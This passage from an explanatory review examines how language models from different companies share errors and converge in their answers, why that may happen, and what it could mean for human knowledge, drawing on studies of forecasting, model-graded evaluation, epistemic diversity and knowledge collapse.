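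All 15 models missed the remaining five questions (1.6%). If they had erred independently, they would all have missed the same question less than once in a hundred million questions, so the errors had some common cause. Manrique and colleagues' explanations make false beliefs about law seem a less likely cause. On two questions the correct option was "both" or "none", which models tend to pass over for a more concrete answer. One required a document that the models had not received. Another was ambiguous, and the last depended on a contested legal doctrine.

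### Three forecasters and one outcome

Spiro had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro give probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether something would happen before a certain date. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. This seems to be stronger evidence than shared errors on multiple-choice exams, since real events determine the answers and no exam writer composes the options.

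The way Spiro defines an error inflates these numbers. He subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the forecast, so a forecast of 70% has an error of −0.3 if the event happens and +0.7 if it doesn't. Both models' errors on a question include the same outcome, so they move together whatever the models predicted. If two forecasters always say 50%, both have an error of −0.5 when the event happens and +0.5 when it doesn't. Their errors are perfectly correlated, even though neither has made any judgement that the other could share.

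Forecasters don't have to be identical for their errors to be highly correlated. If half the events occur and two forecasters independently pick numbers at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86, which is higher than the models' average correlation.

Spiro compares the models with people, whose errors he says typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. That range comes from earlier research, not from people answering these 568 questions, so the difference between models and people could reflect the method or the questions. A fairer test would measure the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't. The outcome is the same within each group, so any remaining correlation has to come from the forecasts.

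Spiro did address another problem: the training text of models released after an event may have included its outcome. When he removed 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence, the average correlation was almost unchanged, at 0.78. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points. This is better evidence of a common tendency than the correlation is. It also matters to anyone who averages the models' forecasts, because averaging doesn't remove an error that all the forecasts have in the same direction. Spiro's other two studies examine whether human forecasters pick up such errors.

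### Newer models and open-ended answers

People mostly ask assistants questions without listing the possible answers. Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate how often models agree, because every wrong answer has to be one of a few options. They can also hide questions that none of the models can answer, because with enough models one will probably guess right.

Chen (2026) shows the size of this second effect in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, which gave a range of models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. There were no questions that all the models got wrong when they had options, but there were 10 (12.7%) that they all got wrong without them. A panel of five AI models marked the free answers, so mistakes shared by the markers could have affected the result.

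Chen also gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2% of the set. That is more than twice the rate of 2.1% to 2.3% that Chen calculated from the correlations between pairs of models, so the whole group seems to share some failures that pairwise correlations don't capture. Some of the 17 may be marking errors, though, because a program compared the answers with a key, and Chen notes that such marking is sensitive to how a model sets out its answer.

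These results count questions that models failed together, which may mean that they lacked the same knowledge or that they gave the same wrong answer. For example, models did very badly on Manrique and colleagues' free-text questions when asked which judge had written a particular ruling of Colombia's Constitutional Court, but the published scores don't show whether they named the same wrong judge.

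Computer code provides a clearer test because invented names are easy to compare. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examines Rust programs written by models, which sometimes refer to components that don't exist. Of the invented module names, 55% came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other invented names. Models could make up a practically unlimited number of names, so random coincidence can't explain this overlap. Naming conventions might explain some of it, since a programmer guessing at a missing name could well arrive at the same one.

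*HalluScore* (2026) measures whether models hallucinate on the same factual questions, but not whether they give the same answer. The overlap was 66% to 70% between models from the same family, such as two versions of Qwen. GPT-5's overlap with most other models was often below 35%. This doesn't contradict the finding that better models make more similar mistakes, because GPT-5 also hallucinated on fewer questions, which limits how much its hallucinations can overlap with those of other models.

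Models also partly share mistakes in everyday arithmetic. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on practical calculations and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between pairs of models in which problems they got right. The highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which come from different companies in different countries.

The evidence on newer models suggests that they fail on many of the same questions, but few tests measure whether they give identical wrong answers in free text, which is what a person comparing two assistants would see. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all failed the same six of 46 questions. The errors included wrong answers that models from both companies gave with high confidence, but there were too few joint mistakes to establish that the models matched more often than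 chance.

### When one model marks another

A user can ask one model whether another's answer is right, instead of comparing two answers. Developers and researchers do this on a large scale because human graders are slow and expensive. Any error the two models share will be marked as correct.

Kim and colleagues had each model grade the others, using its own answers as the answer key. Each model overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it counted shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their right answers wrong when its own were wrong.

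Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers by 39 others to questions from MMLU-Pro, without seeing the key. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers by Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher marks, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. They point out that this is a correlation. To show that similarity causes the favouritism, researchers would need to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, and nobody has a good way to do that.

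Using a judge model from another leading company may not do much to avoid shared mistakes. Hossain and colleagues had models choose the better of two replies and compared their errors. Leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Gemini. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one, whose weights anyone can download, was only 0.07. On a second set of replies, the leading models lost most of their advantage in accuracy, but their errors remained about as correlated as before. The GPT, Claude and Grok judges still had clearly more similar errors than the open-weight judges did, while the Gemini judges no longer differed much from the open-weight ones. The experiment does not show why the errors were correlated.

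### What a second opinion is worth

Hossain and colleagues' figures give a rough estimate of how many of one judge's mistakes a second judge would catch. Their leading judges were right about 89% of the time. If two of them answer a two-option question and their errors have a correlation of 0.42, the second will repeat about 48% of the first one's mistakes and catch the other 52%. If their errors were independent, the second would catch 89%.

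The two judges agree on about 89% of questions. When they agree, they are wrong 6% of the time, compared with 11% for one judge alone and 1.5% if the two judges' errors were independent. So a person who accepts only the answers both judges agree on, and looks elsewhere for the rest, roughly halves her risk of accepting a wrong answer. A second opinion could help more on open-ended questions, because two models that are both wrong may give different answers, though the invented Rust names show that they often give the same one.

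Another remedy, taking a majority vote among models, often does worse than using the best model alone. Chen tried all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On average, the vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard set of questions and 2 points less accurate on an easier one, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. Among models of similar accuracy, Chen found that combining answers from three different models was about 2.7 points more accurate than combining three answers from the best one, but this gain was clear on only one kind of test.

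The same trade-off between accuracy and variety appears in Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, in which each firm used a language model to rank applicants and could hire one person. The firms hired the fewest strong applicants when they all used the same model. The firms did best when they used the newest model from each of several AI companies, even though those models agreed with one another more than randomly chosen models did. However, applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when all the firms used a single model, as Peng and Garg's theory predicts.

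A model that makes a poor voter can still be useful for checking other models' answers. Because the open-weight models' errors correlated so little with those of the leading judges, an open-weight model could flag mistakes that a second leading model would repeat, though it would also raise many false alarms.

These estimates apply to models working from their training alone. Manrique and colleagues deliberately kept their models off the web, and leaderboard exams also test models unaided. Many assistants, however, search the web before they reply. If two assistants read different pages, they might expose more of each other's mistakes than these tests suggest. But they could also find the same false page and agree on an error that neither model would have made without it.

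## Why models from different companies come to resemble each other

Similarity between models is a defect when they agree on something false, or when they all give the same answer to a question that has many good answers. Agreement is harmless when a question has a single right answer and the models all give it, as perfect models would.

Different causes of similarity call for different remedies. If models make the same errors because they learned from the same web pages, a developer could train on other text. If models become more alike as they become more accurate, the similarity would be harder to remove, since a developer might have to accept a less accurate model to get a different one.

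### Questions with many good answers

Accuracy can't explain why models agree on a request that has no right answer, so open-ended requests are a good place to look for other causes. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 such requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each from each of 25 models. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Identical texts would have a similarity score of 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. Answers to the same request from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

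Much of that score comes from answering the same request. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured pairs of answers that met the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median pair still scored 0.70 to 0.72. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as these did, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. But that comparison used repeated answers from a single model, so it is weak evidence about similarity between different companies' models.

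Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, so without human answers to the same request, nobody can tell whether the models narrowed human expression or reproduced it.

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from seven developers. In one test, respondents listed uses for objects such as a fork. The models' lists were closer to one another in meaning than the people's lists were (an average distance of 0.46, against 0.74 for people), although the models' individual ideas were about as original. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word answers, to remove differences in phrasing, the gap halved (0.71 for models, 0.85 for people). The models' answers also varied less than the people's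 in the other two tests.

*Artificial Hivemind* covered only English requests. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found that different models' answers were also more alike than different people's in every language it tested except Basque. The similarity is mostly in meaning. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared answers from different models with repeated answers from one model. A higher score means that changing models makes less difference. Similarity of meaning scored 0.905, while two measures of shared wording scored 0.341 and 0.505. A reader who compares two assistants may therefore see different sentences and not notice that they make the same point.

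### What each cause predicts

Jiang and colleagues leave open why models from different companies resemble each other. Spiro suggests that the forecasting models make common errors because of overlapping training text, human-feedback tuning and similar architecture, but does not separate the effects of these causes. Doing so would require testing cases where the three explanations lead to different predictions.

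| Possible cause | How it would make models alike | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping training text | Models learn the same false or one-sided claims | A developer with different text gets different errors |
| The same architecture | Networks of one design find the same things hard to learn | A different design trained on the same text makes different errors |
| Tuning on similar preferences | Raters in every company reward the same kind of answer | Models are more alike after tuning than before it |
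| Training on other models' outputs | One model's mistakes become another's lessons | A model repeats errors peculiar to the model it learned from |
| The same search index | Assistants read the same pages | Shared errors change when search is off or the index differs |
| Accuracy | Models approach the same correct answers | The errors that remain are on questions that every model finds hard |

Wenger and Kenett found that five models from Meta's Llama family, which share a developer and much of their design, were barely more alike on the uses test than models from unrelated companies (an average distance of 0.441 against 0.445). If that is right, most of the similarity between models comes from something common to the whole industry. However, the comparison had very little statistical power, so it could easily have missed greater similarity within the Llama family.

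### The same text and the same design

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of models' legal judgements, points to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a likely source of overlap between developers' training text.

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) argues that such overlap has given models the same errors about the history of writing. It checked the output of four model families on a sample of 300 scripts. All four attributed some features to scripts too often and others too rarely, and they erred in the same direction on the same features. The study attributes this to the web text the models share, reasoning that the four families differ in nearly every other respect. But *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* lists other things leading models have in common, including their basic architecture, next-word prediction and similar tuning. The result is consistent with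 the shared-text explanation but doesn't rule out these other causes.

The Basque exception also suggests that models resemble each other partly because they learn from the same text. The web has far less Basque than English, so models have less shared material to learn from, and their answers in Basque varied more than people's did. But their answers may also have varied because they know Basque poorly, and a single language is weak evidence.

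Leading models share an architecture, the transformer, which relates each word of a text to the words before it. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compared transformers with two other designs, Mamba and RWKV, as they trained. Three simple properties of words (how common they are, which short sequences they occur in, and how close they are in meaning to the surrounding text) accounted for much of the models' behaviour. The influence of each property changed during training in the same pattern across designs, sizes and training texts. The study concludes that the task of predicting the next word may shape this process more than anything else.

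That is weak evidence against architecture as the main cause. The Mamba and RWKV models had 130 to 169 million weights, tiny by current standards, and the study followed how models learn rather than which false claims they end up with. For the same reason, it doesn't settle the shared-text prediction. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on different text and compare their wrong answers.

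If models resemble each other mainly because they are trained to predict the next word, every developer has the same problem. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that next-word prediction favours common continuations and smooths over unusual ones. But prediction narrows the range of what a model writes only if the model has learned rare things badly or if something later steers it towards common ones. For example, if 30% of a book's reviews are hostile, a model that had learned the probabilities perfectly and chose its words according to them would write a hostile review 30% of the time.

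### Tuning for similar tastes

Preference tuning could do that steering. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) use the term "generative monoculture" in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* for model output that is narrower than the human text the model learned from. They took 742 books from Goodreads with ten human reviews each, had models write up to ten reviews of each book, and used a classifier to label every review as positive or negative.

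| Who wrote the reviews | Books with almost entirely positive reviews |
|---|---|
| People on Goodreads | 2.8% |
| Llama 2 before tuning | 5.9% |
| Vicuna (Llama 2 trained further on example answers) | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 chat (tuned with human feedback) | 82.1% |

The untuned model came close to the human range, and the model tuned on human preferences was furthest from it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote almost entirely positive reviews for every book when given the same plain instruction.

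Wu and colleagues tried to restore the variety by changing the sampling settings, which control how often a model picks a less likely word. More randomness helped a little, but it soon made the text incoherent. At the most random settings in their main tests, only about half of Llama 2 chat's reviews passed a check for coherence. Asking the model to write as a particular person worked better. It reduced the share of books with almost entirely positive reviews from 82.1% to 58.1%, still far above the human figure.

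Users sometimes want less varied answers. The models' solutions to programming problems used a smaller range of algorithms than people's did, but they were more than twice as likely to be correct.

Two models can each narrow their range of answers without becoming more alike, if they narrow towards different answers. In Wu and colleagues' data, the models narrowed in the same direction, as one would expect if raters everywhere prefer a friendly review. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reports in its literature summary that researchers have identified training after pre-training as the main cause of less varied output more consistently than any other factor.

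Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, dispute that account. In controlled experiments, they varied the example answers used for tuning and checked which questions the tuned models answered alike. The examples could reveal and amplify convergence but could not introduce it. Fortier and colleagues also got base models to converge through prompting alone, and they conclude that models probably learn to give similar answers in pre-training.

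The two findings can both be right. A base model can imitate a hostile reviewer as readily as a kind one, but tuning or a prompt may select a single voice, that of the helpful assistant. Every base model may already produce much the same responses in that voice. In that case, tuning would bring out a similarity whose content came from pre-training, and a company that changed only its raters would remove at most part of that similarity.

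Two models with the same base weights but different tuning offer another test of whether tuning matters more than the base model. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compared models' preferences among 15 outcomes. The preferences of Llama 3.1-70B and Hermes 3.1, which both start from Llama's base weights, correlated at only 0.05. Llama's correlation with DeepSeek, which has none of its weights, was 0.60. The low correlation between Llama and Hermes may reflect noise rather than tuning, because Hermes gave a usable answer only 37.1% of the time and its preferences correlated weakly with every other model's.

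Tuned models can still produce some alternatives when prompted to. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for a metaphor in the voice of a poet who avoids clichés, or telling the model to avoid what most models would write, reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and more of the answers were impossible to classify.

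These experiments on tone, ideas and preferences support the prediction that tuning makes models' answers more alike. They don't show whether tuning also makes models give the same wrong answer to a factual question, which could happen if raters share a popular misconception and reward answers that repeat it.

### Learning from other models and from the same pages

Developers can deliberately train a model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation. They can also do it by accident when they collect web pages that people wrote with an AI assistant. Jiang and colleagues mention this accidental training as a possible reason for the similarity they found.

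*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) finds that models that learn from one another can pick up concepts their own training text lacked, but can also come to behave alike. The theory assumes that all the new text in each update comes from models, but developers also add human writing, so it can't show how much of today's similarity comes from this process.

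Models that lack the same fact could end up repeating the same error if they learn from other models' output. If a travel site published one assistant's guess at when the small town's bridge opened, and the next generation of models learned it, all three assistants might give that year instead of three different ones.

The best evidence that one model learned from another would be if it repeated errors that originated in the other model and that no person had written. Matching errors alone are not enough. Kim and colleagues found that when Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong, their mistakes were almost identical. That could be because one learned from the other, because they have a common starting point, or for some other reason.

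Search indexes affect an assistant only after training, so they can't explain the shared errors on exams that models took without searching. In the products people use, a common index could add shared errors, or remove some by leading assistants to up-to-date pages. To measure the net effect, researchers would have to ask the same assistants the same questions with search on and off, and then with different indexes.

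### Accurate models and the same world

The remaining explanation is that good models become alike because they describe the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a model's representations, the lists of numbers it computes internally for a word, a sentence or a picture. Different networks use different numbers, so researchers compare the distances between representations, for example by checking whether two networks both place "cat" nearer to "dog" than to "bus". Huh and colleagues report that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure these distances in increasingly similar ways. They propose that models are converging on one statistical model of reality. The hypothesis is named after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

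*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) questioned the measurements of similarity between models. Larger networks have more layers to compare, so the best match among them will be higher by chance. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), most of the growth in overall similarity disappeared after a correction for chance. Larger models still agreed more about which items are nearest neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours are. Shi, Han and colleagues reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that the correction may itself have removed the wider trend, and they consider the question open.

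In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated one model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent texts, into another's without any examples of the same text embedded by both models. This worked across models with different architectures, sizes and training data, so the models must arrange texts in similar enough patterns for a program to line them up.

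None of this work measures errors. Two models can both represent a drug as similar to closely related drugs and still give different doses. Similar representations also don't show that the world is the cause, because learning from similar writing could produce them too. The comparison between vision and language models is better evidence that the world is the cause, since pictures and sentences are different kinds of data, but people chose what to photograph as well as what to write about.

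Accuracy also can't explain why models make the same mistakes, only why they agree on what is true. *Shared Imagination* (2024) tested models on questions with no true answer. Models invented multiple-choice questions about things that do not exist and named one answer as correct. Thirteen models from four families then picked the "correct" answer 54% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The models can't have learned these answers from facts about the world. They may invent things in similar ways, or the wording of the options may have given the intended answer away.

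Goel and colleagues partly tested the prediction about hard questions and found little support for it, since models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. More accurate models also tend to be newer, and their developers may have used more of the same web text, more tuning and more text written by other models. Any of these causes could therefore explain why more accurate models make more similar errors. Researchers can separate the causes by comparing finished models only if some of the models are equally accurate and differ in just one of these respects.

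## Whether chatbots narrow the range of what people learn

Checking an assistant's statements can't reveal what all assistants leave out, such as the passport rule that none of them mentioned to the traveller. To study these omissions, researchers have to compare the whole range of claims that models make about a subject with the range available elsewhere.

### Counting claims by meaning

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025; revised August 2026) measures epistemic diversity, its term for the variety of distinct claims about the world in a set of answers. The researchers gave each model the same 200 requests on each topic, such as writing an essay about it. A language model then split every answer into separate claims, and software grouped the claims by meaning, putting two together only if each implied the other.

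This test is stricter than comparing answers by their embeddings, as Jiang and colleagues did. "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its negation have an embedding similarity score of 0.94. When Wright and colleagues applied the embedding method to their own data, most models looked about equally uniform, and differences that the claim count had revealed disappeared.

To turn the groups into a score, they take the share p of all claims that falls into each group and calculate:

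diversity = exp(−Σ p ln p)

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the distribution, which is highest when the claims are spread evenly. Its exponential is the effective number of claims. Suppose a model makes 100 statements about a historical event, and they express only four different claims.

| How the 100 statements divide | Entropy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 1.39 | 4.00 |
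| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0.94 | 2.56 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 0.17 | 1.18 |

All four claims appear in every row, so a simple count would give 4 each time. But in the last row, hardly anyone who asks about the event will see more than one of them, and the score of 1.18 reflects this.

An AI judge estimated that about 14% of the claims the software left ungrouped belonged in an existing group. These misses inflate the scores somewhat. Before comparing scores, Wright and colleagues trimmed the samples to account for how much of its source's full range each sample had probably captured.

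### Twenty-seven models and a Google search

The study covers 27 models from four families (GPT, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) and 155 topics. Some topics are general, such as democracy or plastic waste, and the rest are people and events from 12 countries. The models produced 1.7 million answers containing 70 million claims. For comparison, Wright and colleagues took up to 40 web pages per topic from a Google search for the topic's name.

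Over the past three years, newer models have given more diverse answers in every family except Qwen. GPT-5's answers contained more than five times as many effective claims as GPT-4o's. This is evidence against the view that models are growing steadily narrower, though the newest model in the study, GPT-5, dates from August 2025.

Every model still scored below the Google pages. Search averaged 3,110 and GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged 2,621, so Wright and colleagues describe search as 18.7% higher than GPT-5. The University of Copenhagen's press release about the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), reversed the comparison and reported that GPT-5 gives at least 18.7% less varied information than Google. The correct figure for that comparison is 15.7%, because the difference of 489 should be divided by 3,110, not 2,621. The "at least" is right, because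 the search samples were less complete than the models' and search would probably have scored higher with more pages.

Both percentages are for the best model only. In Wright and colleagues' regression, the average model working from its training alone scored about 940, less than a third of the search score.

Retrieval raised that average to about 1,596, closing roughly 30% of the gap. It helped more with general topics and those about the United States, India, Russia, France and China than with other topics. The search ran from the United States. Retrieval can only add variety that the search engine finds, and countries whose topics had more varied search results gained more from it (a correlation of 0.73).

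Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. Compared with medium-sized models, small ones scored about 219 higher on diversity and large ones 186 lower. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so return to the same material. This pattern comes from open models with 1 to 72 billion weights, because OpenAI does not disclose the size of its models. It may not hold for the much larger models behind popular assistants.

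Wright and colleagues scored each model separately, so these scores don't show whether different models leave out the same things. Two models could each cover a narrow range and still complement each other. Their comparison with Wikipedia comes closer to measuring a shared omission. For eight countries, they checked which of the models' claims also appeared in the English Wikipedia or in the local-language edition. Across the models, the claims found in the English edition were significantly more varied than those found in the local edition for five countries, and the reverse was true for none of the eight. Someone who asks in English about an event in one of those five countries is therefore more likely to get what English speakers have written about it than what people there have written.

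The study probably misses the worst omissions because Wright and colleagues chose only topics with a reasonably developed English Wikipedia article, which excludes obscure subjects like a small town's bridge.

### Whether more variety is better

A set of answers can be varied because many of the claims in it are false. If one assistant makes four true claims about a drug equally often, its diversity score is 4. If another makes the same four claims and four false ones, all equally often, its score is 8. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that researchers also need to consider accuracy and relevance.

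This matters most for Wright and colleagues' finding about model size, because small models generally know less than large ones, so some of their extra variety may consist of mistakes. The web pages may contain errors too. The Wikipedia comparison suggests a partial remedy, which is to count only claims that also appear in a trusted source. Wright and colleagues used that filter to compare languages, but did not report whether search and the small models would still show more variety with it.

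Relevance is just as important. The six-month passport rule matters more to the traveller than a dozen facts about the history of visas, but it counts as one claim in the score, the same as each of those facts.

Diversity across many answers is also a poor measure of what one person learns. Suppose a subject has ten important facts. A good summary covers six, while a typical web page covers three, and different pages cover different ones. Someone who reads the summary learns twice as much as someone who opens one page. But if everyone in a town reads only the summary, nobody learns the other four facts. If they open different pages instead, somebody probably learns each fact. Whether the town is better off with the different pages depends on whether people who need a fact can find someone who knows it.

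The advantage of search also depends on people opening different pages. If everyone in the town clicks on the top result, they all learn the same three facts and would have done better with the summary. Wright and colleagues' baseline pools up to 40 pages, far more than most people open. Some of the pages were also very long, so the average was 12,836 tokens (words or parts of words), six times the median of 2,132. The study therefore measures what a population could find through search, which may be much more than people actually read.

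### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Knowledge in an archive has no effect if nobody looks for it. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people, along with a narrowing of what they think is available and worth having. He uses a model to examine when AI answers could cause this, even though they seem only to make information easier to get.

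The model represents everything there is to know as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each round, 25 people each choose to buy a sample from the whole curve, buy a cheaper AI sample from the middle, or do nothing. By default, AI samples leave out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre, which is over 40% of the curve. The public's picture of the world is an estimate from the 100 most recent samples.

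People earn more when their sample moves the public picture closer to the truth. This could correct the problem, because rare knowledge becomes more valuable as fewer people supply it. But people judge the two sources by what samples earned in earlier rounds. If they learn slowly, or if AI is cheap enough, they keep buying AI samples from the middle of the range, and the public picture loses rare knowledge.

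Each new generation then takes the existing public picture as the full range of knowledge, so the AI samples it buys come from the middle of an already narrower curve. Peterson measures the distance between the public picture and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they cost 20% less, and 0.40 when they cost half as much. In the text, he describes the last two as 2.3 and 3.2 times further from the truth than the first, but the ratios of his distances are about 2.4 and 4.4. Rounding could explain only the first discrepancy.

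These numbers illustrate a mechanism and aren't a forecast, since Peterson stresses that the curve is a metaphor. The result also depends heavily on two assumptions. If AI samples cover everything within two standard deviations of the centre, the effect is minimal. Without the turnover of generations, the public loses some of the tails, but the loss doesn't grow into a collapse. Peterson suggests that chains of AI systems could take the place of generations, for example when someone reads an AI summary of an article written with AI.

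If people move from a source with a diversity score of 3,110 to one with a score of 2,621, the range of information they encounter can narrow even while the second source becomes more diverse. The rising diversity that Wright and colleagues present as a counter to fears of knowledge collapse therefore doesn't rule it out. Nobody has yet measured the range of information a population encounters over time, so knowledge collapse remains a hypothesis.

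### How model collapse differs

Model collapse is the degradation of a model trained repeatedly on text that models wrote. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), the model first reproduces rare patterns less and less often, while its average performance looks stable. Later its output becomes narrower and less accurate, and in extreme cases it writes nonsense. Peterson cites an example from Shumailov and colleagues in which a small model, continuing a passage about medieval church towers, was listing jackrabbits by the ninth generation of training.

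Knowledge collapse is a loss of knowledge among people, and it can occur without any change in the models. If a stable model always gives the same common answers and people stop looking elsewhere, the public forgets the rest. By contrast, if a model began producing obvious nonsense, its users would probably go back to books.

Having several models may slow model collapse. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model, then trained the copies for ten rounds on their pooled output. They measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text. A single model did best in the first few rounds because its data wasn't split, but it deteriorated quickly. Over the ten rounds, four models did best on average. Diversity still helped when 10% of the training text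 in each round was original.

Despite its title, this experiment tested model collapse and involved no people. The models had at most about 350 million weights, a tiny fraction of the number in leading models, and developers don't repeatedly train models mainly on the models' own output. The experiment does show that the best number of models can depend on how far ahead one looks, since concentrating all the data in one model can be better at first and worse later.

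### When good advice discourages learning

In Peterson's model, people lose rare knowledge because AI answers leave it out. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a loss that could happen even if AI advice were excellent. Its model separates general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor needs both. When she works through a hard case, she learns about her patient and also adds a little to general medical knowledge. She benefits from what she learns about her patient, but the benefit of adding to general knowledge goes almost entirely to other people, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work.

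AI in this model gives advice about the particular case. The doctor can then do well with less effort, but less effort also means less new general knowledge. Let X be the precision of general knowledge (higher precision means smaller likely errors) and e the effort each person makes. In a simplified notation, the model is:

next generation's X = 1 / (d + 1/(X + pe))

chance of a good decision = G(X) × G(s + qe + A)

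Here d is how much the world changes between generations, and p is how much effort adds to general knowledge. A person knows s about their own case without trying, learns qe through effort, and gets A from the AI. G gives the chance that an estimate with a given precision is close enough to the truth. The two chances multiply because a decision succeeds only if both kinds of knowledge are good enough.

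For example, let d = 0.2, p = 10, s = 1 and q = 4, and let effort e lower a person's payoff by e^1.2/1.2. Suppose AI is introduced with A = 1, so people learn as much from it about their own case as they knew without effort.

| Generation | Decisions that succeed |
|---|---|
| Before AI | 58% |
| First with AI | 66% |
| Second | 61% |
| Third | 57% |
| Tenth | 41% |

The first generation benefits because it still has the general knowledge that earlier generations built up. Later generations do almost nothing to renew that knowledge while the world keeps changing, and the share of decisions that succeed eventually falls towards zero. Even allowing for the effort they save, people are worse off from the fourth generation on. If the AI were a fifth as precise, general knowledge would shrink but survive, and about 54% of decisions would succeed in the long run.

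In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, whether general knowledge can vanish depends largely on the exponent in the cost of effort. They prove that general knowledge recovers from near zero if the exponent is above 1.25. Below that, people react in an extreme way, cutting their effort to less than a sixteenth of its previous level when the reward for a little more effort halves. With an exponent of 2, a common choice in economics, AI can reduce general knowledge but can't destroy it.

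Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured how sharply people react. The best evidence they cite comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. The number of questions there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. That fits the theory, but programmers may still be working through the same problems in private chats and company wikis. They may also be using the time they save to solve harder problems and publish what they learn. Kallel and El Louadi say that if people systematically did this, the model's central mechanism would fail.

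Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations and argues that adding them would change its main results about stability. The objection is plausible, since older people can pass on general knowledge that younger ones no longer work out for themselves, but it needs a model to show how much difference overlapping generations would make.

Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that society may be better off with less accurate AI advice. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary by the Stone Center, which published their paper, describes a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Such a cap would deliberately give patients worse advice now to protect medical knowledge later, based on a parameter that nobody has estimated. Improving the forums, repositories and professional networks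 where people pool what they learn would have much smaller drawbacks. This always raises welfare in the model, and Kallel and El Louadi prefer it.

The mechanism doesn't depend on having few model families, because people would have the same reason to work less if everyone used a different AI. The theory therefore doesn't show that shared blind spots are dangerous. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), addresses concentration more directly. In their model, AI learns from people's beliefs and feeds its answers back to them. Replacing several specialised systems, each trained on local or topic-specific data, with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one subject.

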